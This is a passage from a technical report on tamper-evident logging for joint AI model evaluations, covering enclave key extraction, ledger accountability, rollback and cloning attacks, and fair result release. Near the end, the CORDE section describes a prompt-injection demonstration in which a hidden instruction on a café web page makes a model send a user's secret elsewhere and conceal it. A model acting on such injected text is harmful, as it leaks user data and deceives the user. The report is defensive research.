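In 2025, several groups of researchers published physical attacks on enclaves. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* describes the most far-reaching, TEE.fail, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. With physical access to a machine, the researchers extracted secret keys from the latest Intel and AMD enclaves, including attestation keys, which let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a genuine enclave. The researchers also used the keys to defeat attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, so the attack threatens both the ledger and the enclave that runs the model.

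Intel repeated in its security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that its products' protections do not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same position, according to SecurityWeek. This exclusion may be reasonable for a customer who worries about hackers and trusts the data centre's staff. But in a joint evaluation, the party with physical access may be the host, and the host may be one of the owners.

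Suppose a dishonest operator uses an extracted key to get a false node admitted to a CCF ledger. The ledger would send that node the same secrets as every other node, and three guarantees would fail:

  - The operator could decrypt the private entries with the ledger secret.
  - The operator could sign any history with the service's private key, so receipts would no longer prove what the real ledger contained. It could also show different histories to different readers.
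  - The operator could bypass the application's rules, for instance by recording a third run as the first.

Adding more nodes makes the ledger less likely to stop, but it doesn't help here, since one false node is enough. It may even add risk by giving more operators physical access to the shared secrets. Both owners should therefore approve every new node, and know where its machine is and who has physical access to it. Letting either owner replace a crashed node alone would be more convenient, but a dishonest owner with an extracted key could then admit a false one.

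Microsoft advises users of its signing ledger to check the nodes' attestations regularly and to test successive receipts for consistency. It says attestation can reveal a compromise of the enclave platform, but a false node would pass that check if the attacker had a valid attestation key. Comparing receipts would still work if readers collectively held receipts from both the true and false versions of the ledger's history.

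Some evidence remains useful even if an attacker breaks the ledger's enclaves. The attacker cannot forge an owner's approval, because each member signs its votes with its own key. Copies that the owners saved before the attack also remain useful, as does a commitment that hides its contents without relying on the ledger's encryption.

### Assigning blame when replicas misbehave

A forged CCF receipt also can't be traced to its forger, because the nodes share the service's key. Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues (2021) note in *IA-CCF* that CCF provides neither correct records nor individual accountability once its hardware is compromised. Their prototype extends CCF to identify the nodes at fault, even if every node is dishonest.

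Each replica has its own signing key, endorsed by the member responsible for it. The primary executes a batch of requests and signs the resulting Merkle roots. The other replicas execute the same requests and sign only if they get the same roots. The ledger stores these signed messages alongside the entries, and a receipt includes signatures from more than two-thirds of the replicas.

With four replicas, a receipt needs three signatures. If two receipts contradict each other, at least two replicas must have signed both, by the same arithmetic as for witnesses. This overlap shows which replicas were dishonest and which members are responsible for them.

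Suppose the test owner has a receipt for an entry recording that the first run aborted. The regulator later asks the ledger for a list of runs and gets a receipt for an answer that shows one run, a pass. An audit would go as follows:

  1. The auditor checks the signatures on both receipts.
  2. An outside enforcer, such as a court or an arbitrator, orders the replicas to hand over the part of the ledger between the two entries, together with a saved copy of the ledger's earlier state.
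  3. The auditor checks that both entries appear in the right places. If the replicas have rewritten the ledger to remove the abort, the signatures on the rewritten part will contradict those on the test owner's receipt.
  4. If both entries are there, the auditor repeats the transactions, starting from the saved state. The correct answer would include the abort, so every replica that signed the false answer is at fault.

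The audit yields publicly verifiable evidence against at least a third of the replicas. The enforcer then penalises the members responsible under a contract they signed in advance. It also penalises members that fail to produce the ledger by a deadline, because otherwise the easiest way to escape a penalty would be to destroy the evidence. The enforcer could mistakenly penalise an honest but slow member, so Shamis and colleagues suggest a deadline of days instead of minutes.

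The extra protection slows the system only slightly. With four replicas on a dedicated cluster, the prototype handled 47,841 transactions a second, with delays below 70 milliseconds. Without receipts it handled 51,209, which is 7% more, although the paper gives the difference as 3%. Auditing the same workload took less time than executing it.

If each owner ran two of four replicas, neither could get a receipt without a signature from at least one of the other's replicas. A dishonest model owner could still try to deceive the test owner's replicas by showing each one a different history. Both of the model owner's replicas would then have to sign both histories, and an audit would implicate only those two replicas.

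The design has two weaknesses for a joint evaluation. It does not assign blame for withheld receipts, so an owner could stop its replicas from recording an abort and leave no contradictory signatures. Shamis and colleagues suggest that the enforcer could monitor requests and impose deadlines, but leave the details to future work. The penalties also depend on an enforcer with power over both owners, which rival states would struggle to find, although two companies can agree on a court.

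### Combining a ledger with outside witnesses

A confidential ledger and a public log with witnesses have different weak points.

| | Confidential ledger (CCF) | Public log with witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against a false history | Enclave hardware and approved software | Enough honest witnesses |
| Secrecy of entries | The ledger encrypts private entries | Submitters must hide the contents themselves |
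| Rules for new entries | Application code enforces them | The operator applies them |
| Control over changes | Members vote, and the ledger records the votes | The operator decides |
| Who can stop it | Operators of half the nodes | The operator, or enough absent witnesses |
| Effect of broken enclave hardware | Secrecy, receipts and rules can all fail | None, unless the log or witnesses use enclaves |

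Outside witnesses can cosign the confidential ledger's roots. The ledger would enforce the rules and keep the private entries encrypted, and readers would reject any receipt whose root lacked enough cosignatures. Someone who stole the service's private key could still sign a history that omits the abort, but honest witnesses that had already cosigned the real history would refuse to cosign the replacement.

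Existing witnesses could not check CCF's own tree. They need a consistency proof for each new root, and the draft profile doesn't define one. Their software also includes a prefix in every node's hash, while CCF omits it. Since CCF's tree has the same shape as the trees that witnesses already check, engineers could add consistency proofs to the profile, but the witnesses would still need new software. It would be simpler for the application inside the enclaves to keep a second, ordinary Merkle tree of the evaluation's records and produce checkpoints from it in the format that witnesses already accept.

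The ledger must send a checkpoint to the witnesses only after committing every entry the checkpoint covers. Otherwise, a witness might cosign a checkpoint that includes the start of a run, and a crash might then erase that entry. The ledger would continue from the entry before it, and the witness would reject every later checkpoint because none could include the lost entry. The witness could not tell the crash from an attempt to rewrite the log.

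Disaster recovery creates the same difficulty if it loses entries that the witnesses have already cosigned. The refusal is useful here because it stops the operator from presenting a truncated ledger as a normal continuation. If both owners have kept their copies, they can supply the missing records, and the application can rebuild the tree up to the last cosigned checkpoint. If nobody has those records, the owners must replace the log and copy its last cosigned checkpoint into the new one, as after any other log failure. A regulator could then use the log size recorded in that checkpoint to work out how many entries were missing.

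## Counting restarts when the enclave keeps no memory of earlier runs

Witnesses and a ledger can preserve the record of an aborted run, but the enclave that runs the model starts with empty memory every time it boots. Its attestation doesn't show how often the same software has run before, so any information about an earlier run has to reach the enclave through the host.

An enclave that must keep data across restarts usually encrypts it and saves it to disk, a process called sealing. The chip derives the key from its own secret and the enclave's identity, so other software and other machines cannot open the file. The host can't read or alter the file either, but it can keep a copy of every version and return any of them later. An old copy passes every check because the enclave wrote it.

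Suppose the evaluation enclave saves its run count in a file, which holds 0 before the first run and 1 once that run has begun. If the host crashes the enclave, restores the file that holds 0 and boots the enclave again, the enclave reports the second run as the first. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) describes the same attack on the messaging service Signal, which lets users recover secret keys with a short PIN and limits the number of wrong guesses. A dishonest cloud provider could make a few guesses, crash the service, restore the old count and guess again. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) points out that the restarted software cannot tell this rollback from an ordinary crash.

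The simplest defence is for the enclave to save nothing, so that both owners must send their secrets into every new enclave, as in the Cambridge protocol for attestable audits. This is a burden when the model is very large or the test takes days. To avoid it, the owners may let the enclave seal the weights and test items, but the host can then restart the evaluation without asking either owner.

### Rollback and cloning

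A host can make an enclave forget a run in two ways. It can roll the enclave back to an earlier state, or it can clone it by running two copies at once. Wilde, Gruel and colleagues (2024), in *The Forking Way*, give a short example of each. An enclave starts in state s0, receives the inputs i1 and i2, and computes each new state with a function f:

```
honest host:  s1 = f(s0, i1), then s2 = f(s1, i2)
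rollback:     s1 = f(s0, i1), restart from s0, then f(s0, i2)
cloning:      copy A computes f(s0, i1), copy B computes f(s0, i2)
```

Under either attack, the enclave processes i2 from a state with no trace of i1. In an evaluation, i1 and i2 could be two slightly different versions of the model. Cloning doesn't require a crash or an outdated file, so checking that the saved file is the latest may not detect it.

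With Intel's SGX enclaves, the host cannot duplicate the memory of a running enclave, and one machine cannot open data sealed on another. But the host can start as many instances of the same software as a machine has room for, and they all get the same sealing key. If the test owner sends its items to one instance and that instance seals them, every other instance on the machine can read them.

In *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) analysed the designs of 72 SGX applications and found that 14 were vulnerable to cloning. Three of these used a monotonic counter, a number that can only go up, to prevent rollback. The other 11 had no protection against cloning or rollback, although seven of the 14 never sealed any state and so had nothing to roll back.

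One of the three was BI-SGX, a service for computing on private data. A proposed fix to its design has the enclave take a number from the counter and seal it with each data item, so that each number should belong to only one item. Briongos and colleagues showed how a host could still give two items the same number.

  1. The host starts two copies of the enclave and gives each a different item.
  2. The first copy raises the counter to 8, and the host pauses it.
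  3. The second copy raises the counter to 9.
  4. The host lets both continue. Both read the counter, get 9, and seal their items under that number.

When a researcher asks for item 9, the host can return either one. Two evaluation runs could get the same run number in the same way, even though the counter never went backwards. Raising the counter and returning its new value in one step would stop this attack, because the copies would get 8 and 9. It would not stop another attack in the study, in which two copies start from the same saved file and check the counter only at startup. One copy then updates its data and the counter, while the other keeps answering from the old data in its memory.

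These results come mainly from reading design documents, and they cover only SGX. The 2026 double-blind pilot and similar evaluations need enclaves that can hold a whole virtual machine and a GPU. Wilde and colleagues expect their findings on cloning to apply to other kinds of enclave because these have similar limitations.

One way to deal with clones is to control the number of instances with leases, or permissions to run, as Fernandez, Brito and colleagues (2023) do in *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality*. Briongos and colleagues had earlier built CloneBuster, which lets an enclave look for copies of itself on the same machine. Each instance fills an agreed part of the processor's cache and measures how quickly it can read its data back. If a clone is using the same part, the two push each other's data out and the reads slow down. CloneBuster scored up to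 0.99 out of 1 on a standard measure that combines missed clones and false alarms, even when running beside a program that used the cache heavily. Wilde and colleagues favour giving each instance its own temporary identity, which suits an evaluation because the enclave already makes a new public key when it boots.

### Counters and replicated services

The usual protection against rollback is a counter that the host cannot turn back. The enclave increments the counter whenever its state changes and seals the new value together with the state. After a restart, it compares the value in the sealed file with the counter and rejects the file if they differ.

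Early SGX machines had such counters, but they were slow and easy to lose. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) reports tests in which raising a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds and the memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. An evaluation that recorded only starts and ends would never come near that limit. More seriously, reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing a battery from the machine deleted all the counters. According to Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, the company's SGX development kit for Linux does not include the counter functions.

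Newer enclaves from Intel and AMD have no counters of their own, so they need another source, such as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. *CHIMERA* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that updating a TPM counter takes about 97 milliseconds and reading it takes 35. The paper also describes how a crash can cause problems whether the enclave raises the counter or saves its state first. If it raises the counter first, a crash before the save leaves no file that matches the counter, and the enclave cannot recover. If it saves first, a crash at the wrong moment allows a rollback. An evaluation should raise the counter first, because a host that exploits the interval between the two steps can then only cause another abort, not hide one.

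A counter on one machine also has no effect on a second machine. The counter can reveal that a file is out of date, but it can't restore the latest version. Replicated services address these weaknesses by keeping the current count, or the data itself, on several machines.

ROTE keeps it in enclaves on a group of machines that protect one another. When an enclave changes its state, it sends a new counter value to the others and waits for enough of them to confirm it. After a restart, it asks them for the value before accepting a saved file. To tolerate f compromised machines and u unavailable ones, the group needs

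```
n = f + 2u + 1
```

members, so it takes four machines to cope with one of each. An update took 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network. Matetic and colleagues showed that an attacker could break the protection only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. A host that owned all the machines could do that, so in a joint evaluation they should belong to different organisations.

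Nimble gives each application an append-only ledger. Ordinary cloud storage holds the entries, and a few small enclaves called endorsers keep the hash of the latest one in memory. When an application restarts, it sends the service a new random number. The endorsers sign that number together with the latest hash, and the application accepts the answer only if enough of them have signed. The host can't reuse an old answer, because that answer contains an earlier random number. The endorsers' software has no command to return to an earlier entry, and Angel and colleagues used a program verifier to prove that the core protocol is safe. A request took about 3 milliseconds with storage in memory, and a write took 30 milliseconds with Microsoft's Azure Table storage.

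Developers have to adapt each application to Nimble, which took three person-months for one large file system. Rollbaccine requires no such changes because it works below the file system, copying disk writes to at least one backup machine. The application waits for the backup only when it requests a permanent write. In most of the tests by Chu and colleagues, throughput fell and delays rose by at most 19%, but an email benchmark that constantly requests permanent writes lost 71% of its throughput. Recovery after a simulated attack took nearly seven minutes, not counting the time to restart the machine, because the system had to recheck a 600 GB disk.

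| Remedy | Where it keeps the current count or data | Measured cost | Main weakness in a joint evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX counter | Memory on the host's machine | 80–250 ms per increase | The host can delete it |
| TPM counter | Security chip on the host's machine | About 97 ms per update | Does not cover other machines |
| ROTE | Enclaves on several machines | 1–2 ms per update on a local network | Fails if someone resets the whole group |
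| Nimble | Endorsers' memory, with entries in cloud storage | About 3 ms, or 30 ms per write with Azure Table | Developers must adapt the software |
| Rollbaccine | Disk copies on backup machines | Up to 19%, but far more with frequent permanent writes | Hides the effects of a rollback from the application |

Rollbaccine outperformed Nimble by a factor of 208 on write-heavy work when Nimble had to protect every write separately. This advantage matters little for an evaluation, which writes rarely. The last weakness in the table matters more, because Rollbaccine lets an application continue as if after an ordinary crash, whereas every restart must be visible in an evaluation.

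Rollbaccine's recovery procedure stops a host from pretending that a machine has crashed, starting a replacement, and then using both by sending different users to each. The procedure gives every restarted machine a new identity and registers the new group of machines in a CCF ledger, which excludes the old group. A joint evaluation could publish that registration as the record of a restart.

### Using the log as the enclave's memory

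A joint evaluation already needs a log outside the host's control, and the enclave can use the same log to track its own history. *Giving State to the Stateless* (Kaptchuk, Green and Miers, 2019) shows how to do this for an enclave that has one secret key, K, but no clock, no lasting storage and no source of random numbers. The host carries all of the enclave's messages and may be dishonest. The ledger accepts entries from anyone and returns a proof of publication, such as a signature, that the enclave can check.

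The enclave runs a program in steps. Each step takes an input, the current state and some random numbers, and produces an output and a new state. In an evaluation, the state might include the number of earlier runs, and the input might specify the model and tests to use. Kaptchuk and colleagues develop their protocol in four attempts.

The enclave encrypts its state with a key K after every step and gives it to the host to keep. The host cannot read or change the state, but can return an old version with a new input. If model A fails, the host can go back to the state before the run and try model B.

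The enclave can store its encrypted state on the ledger and continue only if it receives the ledger's contents, including that state, with a valid proof of publication. The host can still supply last week's copy of the ledger with last week's proof. Both are genuine, and an enclave without a clock cannot detect that they are out of date.

**Commit each input on the ledger first.** The host keeps the encrypted state again, but the state now includes a step number. Before each step, the host must publish a commitment to the input, which fixes the input without revealing it. The enclave runs the step only if all of these conditions hold:

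  1. The proof of publication is valid.
  2. The number of entries for this enclave matches the step number in the saved state.
  3. The latest entry is the commitment that the host has supplied.
  4. The commitment matches the input.

Suppose the host has published a commitment to model A as the first entry, and A fails. To try model B from the original state, the host would need a ledger whose first entry commits to B, and no such ledger exists. If the host publishes a commitment to B now, it becomes the second entry. Only the state left by the first run has the step number that matches the second entry, and that state includes the failure.

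The host can still give the enclave the old state, the old copy of the ledger and the old input, and the enclave will run the step again. If the program uses new random numbers each time, the output may differ, so the host could repeat the step until model A passed.

**Derive the randomness from the input.** In the final version, the enclave computes its random numbers with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key but are always the same for the same input:

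```
(next state key, random numbers) = PRF_K(hash of the latest ledger entry)
```

Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it, so the random numbers depend on the whole history. The host can repeat a step but gets the same output every time.

The protocol therefore makes hidden reruns useless, although it doesn't prevent them. The host could publish model A again to get new random numbers, because the new entry would have a new hash. But each attempt adds an entry that everyone can count, and the host can't predict which entry would produce a favorable result because it doesn't know K. Kaptchuk and colleagues prove that the host learns no more than it would if a trusted party ran the program and remembered the state. Each proof of publication that the host forges would let it run the program for one extra step from an old state.

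In the main version of the protocol, the host may run the same program many times under different identifiers, each with its own history, so a model owner could start again with a clean record. Kaptchuk and colleagues also describe a one-time version, in which the enclave calculates the identifier from K and the program. But an enclave with a different K would calculate a different identifier, so the owners should agree on one identifier for the whole evaluation and send their secrets only to enclaves that use it.

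The ledger must also have a single history. If a log's operator showed the enclave two branches, the host could commit to model A on one and model B on the other. The proof of publication should therefore be a checkpoint with enough witness cosignatures. Kaptchuk and colleagues considered a certificate log for this role and found it inefficient, because the enclave would have to read the entire log to be sure it had missed no relevant entries. An evaluation log with a few dozen entries would be short enough to read in full.

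The scheme also depends on keeping K secret. An attacker who extracts K, perhaps through a physical attack like TEE.fail, can compute the random numbers and decrypt the saved states.

The prototype used SGX with a private test version of the Bitcoin blockchain, and its program only joined pieces of text. Each step took about 10 milliseconds of computation, after 1.2 seconds to start the enclave. On the real Bitcoin network, a step would wait about 70 minutes for confirmation. A log with witnesses could collect its cosignatures within seconds.

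### Repeating a model's answers exactly

The protocol makes a replay harmless only if the program gives exactly the same output each time. Language models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a list of likely ones. The enclave can make these choices repeatable by deriving the random numbers from the ledger entry.

Rounding errors are harder to control. Computers round the results of most calculations with fractions, so the order of an addition can change the answer. In standard 64-bit arithmetic,

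```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6
```

A GPU divides long sums among many small processors. The order in which it combines their results can depend on timing, the type of chip and the number of prompts it is handling at once. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks. All the text after that token may then be different, even if the model always picks the most likely token.

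This can be enough to change a verdict. Suppose a model must answer 400 of 500 questions correctly. It always gets 397 right, and five others each come out right half the time, depending on rounding. The model passes if it gets at least three of those five right, which happens in half of all runs. If the host can secretly run the evaluation five times and keep the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. Wilde and colleagues warn that a host can do the same with clones, by running several copies of a randomised computation and choosing the output it prefers.

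The owners could require software that always adds numbers in the same order, runs on one type of chip and processes a fixed number of prompts at a time. This usually makes the model slower. They could test this setup in advance by running a public model many times in different enclaves and comparing hashes of all the answers. Alternatively, they could record every unpredictable event during a run and replay it, but Chu and colleagues note that this greatly reduces performance.

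Evaluations of AI agents are harder still to repeat, because an agent may search the web, call other programs or depend on the time of day. Each outside response is a new input, so the host would have to commit it to the ledger before the enclave used it. In a test with thousands of such responses, committing them could take longer than running the model.

Counting every execution would be safer than relying on exact repetition. Kaptchuk and colleagues designed their protocol for devices without random numbers, but current processors can supply them. When the evaluation enclave boots, it can generate a new key pair and request a log entry containing the public key. It would load the model only after receiving a cosigned checkpoint and an inclusion proof for that entry. A restarted enclave would have a different key, so it would reject the old entry, and two clones would each need their own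 entry. The enclave could also read the earlier entries and include the number of previous starts in its signed result.

This rule works even if the model gives different answers each time. It requires both owners to check that the enclave's software enforces it, and it assumes that the hardware prevents the host from copying a running enclave. Deriving the random numbers from the log entry would still be worthwhile, because it stops the host from choosing favourable ones.

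### Restarts that the owners allow

An honest evaluation may need to return to an earlier state. For example, a test of 500 items might crash after item 300, and repeating the first 300 could be expensive. Most rollback defences would reject the saved work if it was no longer the latest version, because they treat every old state as an attack.

Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, present REBOUND, a system that allows rollbacks but records them. They designed it for companies that need to undo a faulty software update. If version 3 is faulty, REBOUND creates a version 4 with the same contents as version 2. The history still contains version 3, and the entry for version 4 records where its contents came from, who asked for the change and why.

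A trusted component called the reference monitor handles every change. It maintains three append-only Merkle trees, for versions, saved snapshots and the audit log, and combines their roots into one hash. To carry out a rollback, the monitor:

  1. checks that the requested version is in the current history and that nobody has withdrawn it;
  2. records the request in the audit log;
  3. adds a new version that contains the hash of the old contents;
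  4. records that the rollback is complete;
  5. raises a hardware counter and seals the new combined hash with the counter's value.

A single hash for all three trees prevents an attacker from mixing old and new records. Without it, a host could present an outdated list in which a withdrawn version still seemed acceptable. In an evaluation, the owners might withdraw a set of test items after discovering that some had leaked, and the host should not be able to put that set back into use.

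A crash could still interrupt the procedure before the last step. An attacker might cause several crashes to prepare a false state for the next counter value. REBOUND therefore raises the counter by two during recovery. If the last complete state had the value 8, recovery moves to 10, and any false state an attacker prepared for 9 becomes useless.

Burke and colleagues tested REBOUND on AMD enclaves in Amazon's cloud, using an automated system for building and releasing software.

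| Task | Added time |
|---|---|
| Build and release a small AI program | Under 1 second |
| Build and release the SQLite database | About 10 seconds on top of 220, or under 5% |
| Roll back to an earlier release | Under 1 second, in a process that took about 20 |

After about 100 releases of 25 files each, an operation took 0.5 to 1 second per file. An evaluation would need to track only a few items, such as the hashes of the model, tests and software, so the delay would be short compared with most runs.

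An authorised user can still misuse REBOUND by ordering an unjustified rollback or giving a false reason. The log shows who did this but doesn't prevent it. Burke and colleagues suggest requiring approval from two of three people for some actions, but leave this to future work. In a joint evaluation, requiring both owners to cosign the start of every run would cover restarts too. REBOUND's hardware counter would need support from an outside log, since the counter may belong to the host.

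The owners would also need a rule about where a restarted run may resume. If the host could choose any saved point, it might return to item 200 whenever the next hundred answers seemed to go badly. The software should therefore resume only from the latest saved point, and the restart entry should identify that point, the aborted run and the reason given for the abort.

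## Releasing keys and results only after an event is logged

If a run can go ahead without a log entry, a party with something to hide loses nothing by leaving the entry out. The remedy is to withhold something the parties need until the entry is in the log. A joint evaluation needs two such rules:

  1. Nobody releases a key that decrypts the model or the test items without proof that the log contains the start of the run.
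  2. Nobody can read the result without proof that the log contains the end of the run.

Proof here means an inclusion proof and a checkpoint with enough cosignatures, not a promise to add the entry later.

Neither rule works well alone. With only the start rule, a host that had seen a bad score could cut the power before the enclave logged it, and the missing score would look like the result of a crash. With only the end rule, a run that stopped early would not appear in the log.

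### Who holds the keys before a run

Each owner can keep its own key and send it to the enclave after checking the start entry. This is the simplest arrangement, but someone at each organisation has to be available for every restart. The owners can avoid this by giving their keys to a service that applies the start rule automatically.

Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023), in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*, describe such a service, called transparent decryption. Several trustees each hold a share of a decryption key, and any m of the n trustees can decrypt a message together. Whoever wants a decryption must first log a request, R. Each trustee remembers the root h of the log it last saw and does the following:

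```
receive:  R, a newer root h', and two proofs
check:    the log with root h' contains R
          the log with root h' extends the log with root h
then:     decrypt with the key share, and replace h with h'
```

A trustee also signs its latest root on request, together with a random number that the requester chose. The test owner could use this signature to check that it and the trustees are looking at the same log.

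Cheval and colleagues used ProVerif, an automatic tool for checking security protocols, to prove that if the trustees follow the rules and a secret is revealed, an owner who can read and verify the log will find the request there. An owner who can't access the log should assume that somebody has decrypted the secret. A regulator could likewise assume that an unreadable evaluation log may contain hidden runs.

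The basic scheme would need a change for evaluations, because a trustee will answer the same logged request twice. This is harmless if the log only has to show whether a secret was released, but in an evaluation the host could log one start and use it to get the keys for two runs. The request should therefore contain the enclave's attestation and the public key the enclave generated at boot, and the trustees should encrypt their answers to that key so that a restarted enclave can't reuse them.

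Google runs a related system in production, with enclaves in place of the trustees. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes an early version, which combines a store of keys with a program that controls who may have them. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version, in which phones encrypt their data and attach a policy listing the programs that may process it. The key service gives the decryption keys only to enclaves running those programs, and tracks how often they have used the data.

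The service keeps the keys and this record of use in the same database, which exists only in the memory of a group of enclaves. An operator who restarts the whole group to erase the record also destroys the keys. In a joint evaluation, a host that erased the history of earlier runs would have to ask both owners for their secrets again, so they would notice.

Key holders can also consider how data has been used before when deciding whether to release a key. Sinha, Gaddam and Kumaresan (2019) argue in *LucidiTEE* for policies in which permission to compute on data depends on its earlier use. For example, the owners could agree that the key holders will refuse a fourth run unless both owners sign a new approval.

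### Holding back the result

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Ekiden*, analysed what goes wrong when an enclave sends a result to a user and a record to a ledger as two separate messages. If only the result arrives, the host can roll the enclave back and try again for a better one. If only the record arrives, the user may lose the result for good. Their solution has four steps:

  1. The enclave gets a new key from a group of key-holding enclaves and sends the user the result, encrypted with that key.
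  2. The user confirms receipt.
  3. The enclave sends the record to the ledger.
  4. When the enclave has proof that the ledger contains the record, it sends the user the key.

Because other enclaves also have access to the key, the host can't destroy the result by switching off the first enclave after step 3. Step 2 would be a problem in an evaluation, since an owner who expected a bad result could refuse to confirm receipt. An evaluation's result is usually a short list of scores, so the enclave could put the encrypted result in the end entry. Anyone with the entry would then have the encrypted result, so nobody would need to confirm receipt.

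Google applies a similar rule when it trains language models for its Android keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that an unencrypted result can leave the enclave only if the key service updates its record at the same moment. In the paper's example, a program trains for 1,000 rounds, saves its progress after every round and releases a version of the model every 10 rounds. If it crashes in round 206, it may resume from the progress saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It may not resume from an earlier round, because it would then release a second version of the round 200 model with different random noise.

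This protects the privacy of the data, but an evaluation also needs a record of runs that don't finish. The host could crash the program in round 206 many times without changing the record, because no new result had come out. Google's system enforces only the end rule, since it doesn't need the start rule. It shows that the end rule is practical in a working product, although the models it has trained so far have at most 10 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

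### The release-token protocol

Ekiden's protocol delivers a result to one user, whereas a joint evaluation involves a model owner and a test owner who don't trust each other. A model owner who reads the result first and dislikes it might disconnect before the test owner can read it. Cryptographers call a protocol fair if either everyone gets the output or nobody does. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties cannot guarantee this for every calculation if one of them may cheat, and later work showed that secure processors alone don't help.

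Choudhuri, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in an Unfair World*, got round this result by adding a public log that both parties can read. Each party has its own enclave. The protocol goes as follows:

  1. The two enclaves check each other's attestations and set up an encrypted connection.
  2. Each owner picks a random string as its half of a release token and gives it to its own enclave, along with half of an encryption key. The enclaves exchange these values. Each can now compute the whole key, K, but does not reveal it.
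  3. Each enclave tells its owner the hash of the complete token, and a range of log positions in which the token must appear.
  4. The owners jointly compute the result in encrypted form, so that only K can decrypt it. Each receives a copy.
  5. The owners send each other their halves of the token. Each combines the two halves and checks the hash.
  6. Either owner posts the complete token to the log.
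  7. Each owner gives its enclave the encrypted result, the token and the log's proof. The enclave checks the token's hash, the proof and the position, and then decrypts the result.

In symbols, with a and b for the two halves and ⊕ for an operation that combines two strings bit by bit:

```
token = a ⊕ b
check = H(token)
the enclave decrypts only if H(posted token) = check
and the token's position is between T and T + Δ
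```

The table shows what happens if a cheating model owner stops at each stage, assuming the start of the run is already in the log.

| The model owner stops | Who can read the result | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| before the test owner has the encrypted result | Nobody, because the test owner keeps its half of the token | A start with no end |
| after receiving the test owner's half, without sending its own | Both owners if the model owner posts the token in time, otherwise nobody | A start, and the token if the model owner posted it |
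| after both have exchanged halves | Both, because the test owner can post the token itself | A start and the token |
| after posting the token | Both, because the test owner can read it in the log | A start and the token |

The limit on positions is there because of the second case, in which only the model owner has the complete token and the test owner has to watch the log for it. The limit lets the test owner stop watching once the log has passed position T + Δ. Otherwise, the model owner could wait until the test owner gave up and post the token months later. A false half fails the hash check in step 5, so sending one is no more useful than sending nothing.

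The owners should set the limit by time, not by number of log positions. Counting positions works in a busy log, but an evaluation log may go weeks without a new entry, and the range would stay open all that time.

In the prototype, an enclave took about 1.2 seconds to start and 0.04 seconds to check the proof and decrypt. The parties computed the encrypted result outside the enclaves with secure multiparty computation, in which they exchange scrambled data and learn only the output. Choudhuri and colleagues chose this method so that an attacker who broke the enclaves could make the protocol unfair but could not read anyone's inputs. The test program searched a list of up to 1,000 items. Running a large language model with secure multiparty computation would be extremely slow, so an evaluation would have to run the model inside an enclave, where an attacker who broke the enclave could read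 the inputs.

Once the owners have exchanged their halves, the protocol also lets them swap shares of a second key and read the result without posting anything. This shortcut is perfectly fair, but an evaluation should not use it because it leaves no record that the run ended.

### An evaluation with only one enclave

The 2026 double-blind pilot ran the model in a single enclave in Google's cloud, so the outside evaluators had no enclave of their own for step 7. Gaddam, Kumaresan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Design Fair Protocols in the Multi-Blockchain Setting*, give a simpler method for this case. If the model owner is the host, it works like this:

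  1. The enclave computes the result and encrypts it with the test owner's public key.
  2. The model owner posts the encrypted result to the log.
  3. The enclave checks the proof and shows the model owner the result.
  4. The test owner finds the entry in the log and decrypts it with its private key.

The model owner can stop the process at step 2, but then it doesn't learn the result either. The method fails if the host secretly helps the test owner, because the host could hand over the encrypted result and never post it. If neither owner trusts the host, it would be safer to encrypt the result with a key that trustees or a separate key service release only on proof that the end entry was logged.

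Every version of the protocol needs a log whose entries both owners can read. Witness cosignatures don't guarantee this, because witnesses receive only hashes. A dishonest log operator could get a checkpoint cosigned, give the proof to the model owner and hide the entry from the test owner. To prevent this, the enclave could also require signatures from two or three mirrors, which store the full entries and serve them to both owners.

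### CORDE: recording each disclosure before it happens

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, November 2026) describes CORDE, the closest working example of the ordering rule in an AI service. CORDE runs a language model in an enclave so that the service's provider can't read users' prompts. The model often has to send data out of the enclave, for example to search the web. CORDE allows this only after it has recorded the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a ledger that the user can inspect.

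In one demonstration, a user told the model a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address without telling the user. The model sent the secret and gave only the opening hours in its answer. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the user could find the outgoing message, including the secret, in the ledger.

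The ledger runs on CCF, in enclaves separate from the model's, and confirms a record only after committing it. On the model's side, a library produces a permit for each message after the ledger confirms the record. The functions that send data out accept only messages with a permit, and each permit works once.

#### Finding missing records

CORDE numbers each user's records consecutively. To read them, the user sends the ledger a random number, and the ledger signs it together with the number of the user's latest record. If the latest is number 4 and the user receives only 1, 2 and 4, the user can tell that record 3 is missing. As in Nimble, the random number prevents an old answer from being reused.

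When many evaluations share a log, an inclusion proof can show a regulator that one run is in it, but the regulator would have to download the whole log to rule out other runs. If the ledger numbers the start and end records of each evaluation separately, the regulator can request one evaluation's records and check that none is missing. This depends on the ledger's software to assign the numbers correctly, which an ordinary transparency log does not do.

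#### Making sure there is only one ledger

A provider could run two copies of the ledger, have the model record its disclosures in one, and show users the other. Both copies would pass attestation, because they run the same approved software. The copy shown to users could be empty even though nothing had been altered or removed.

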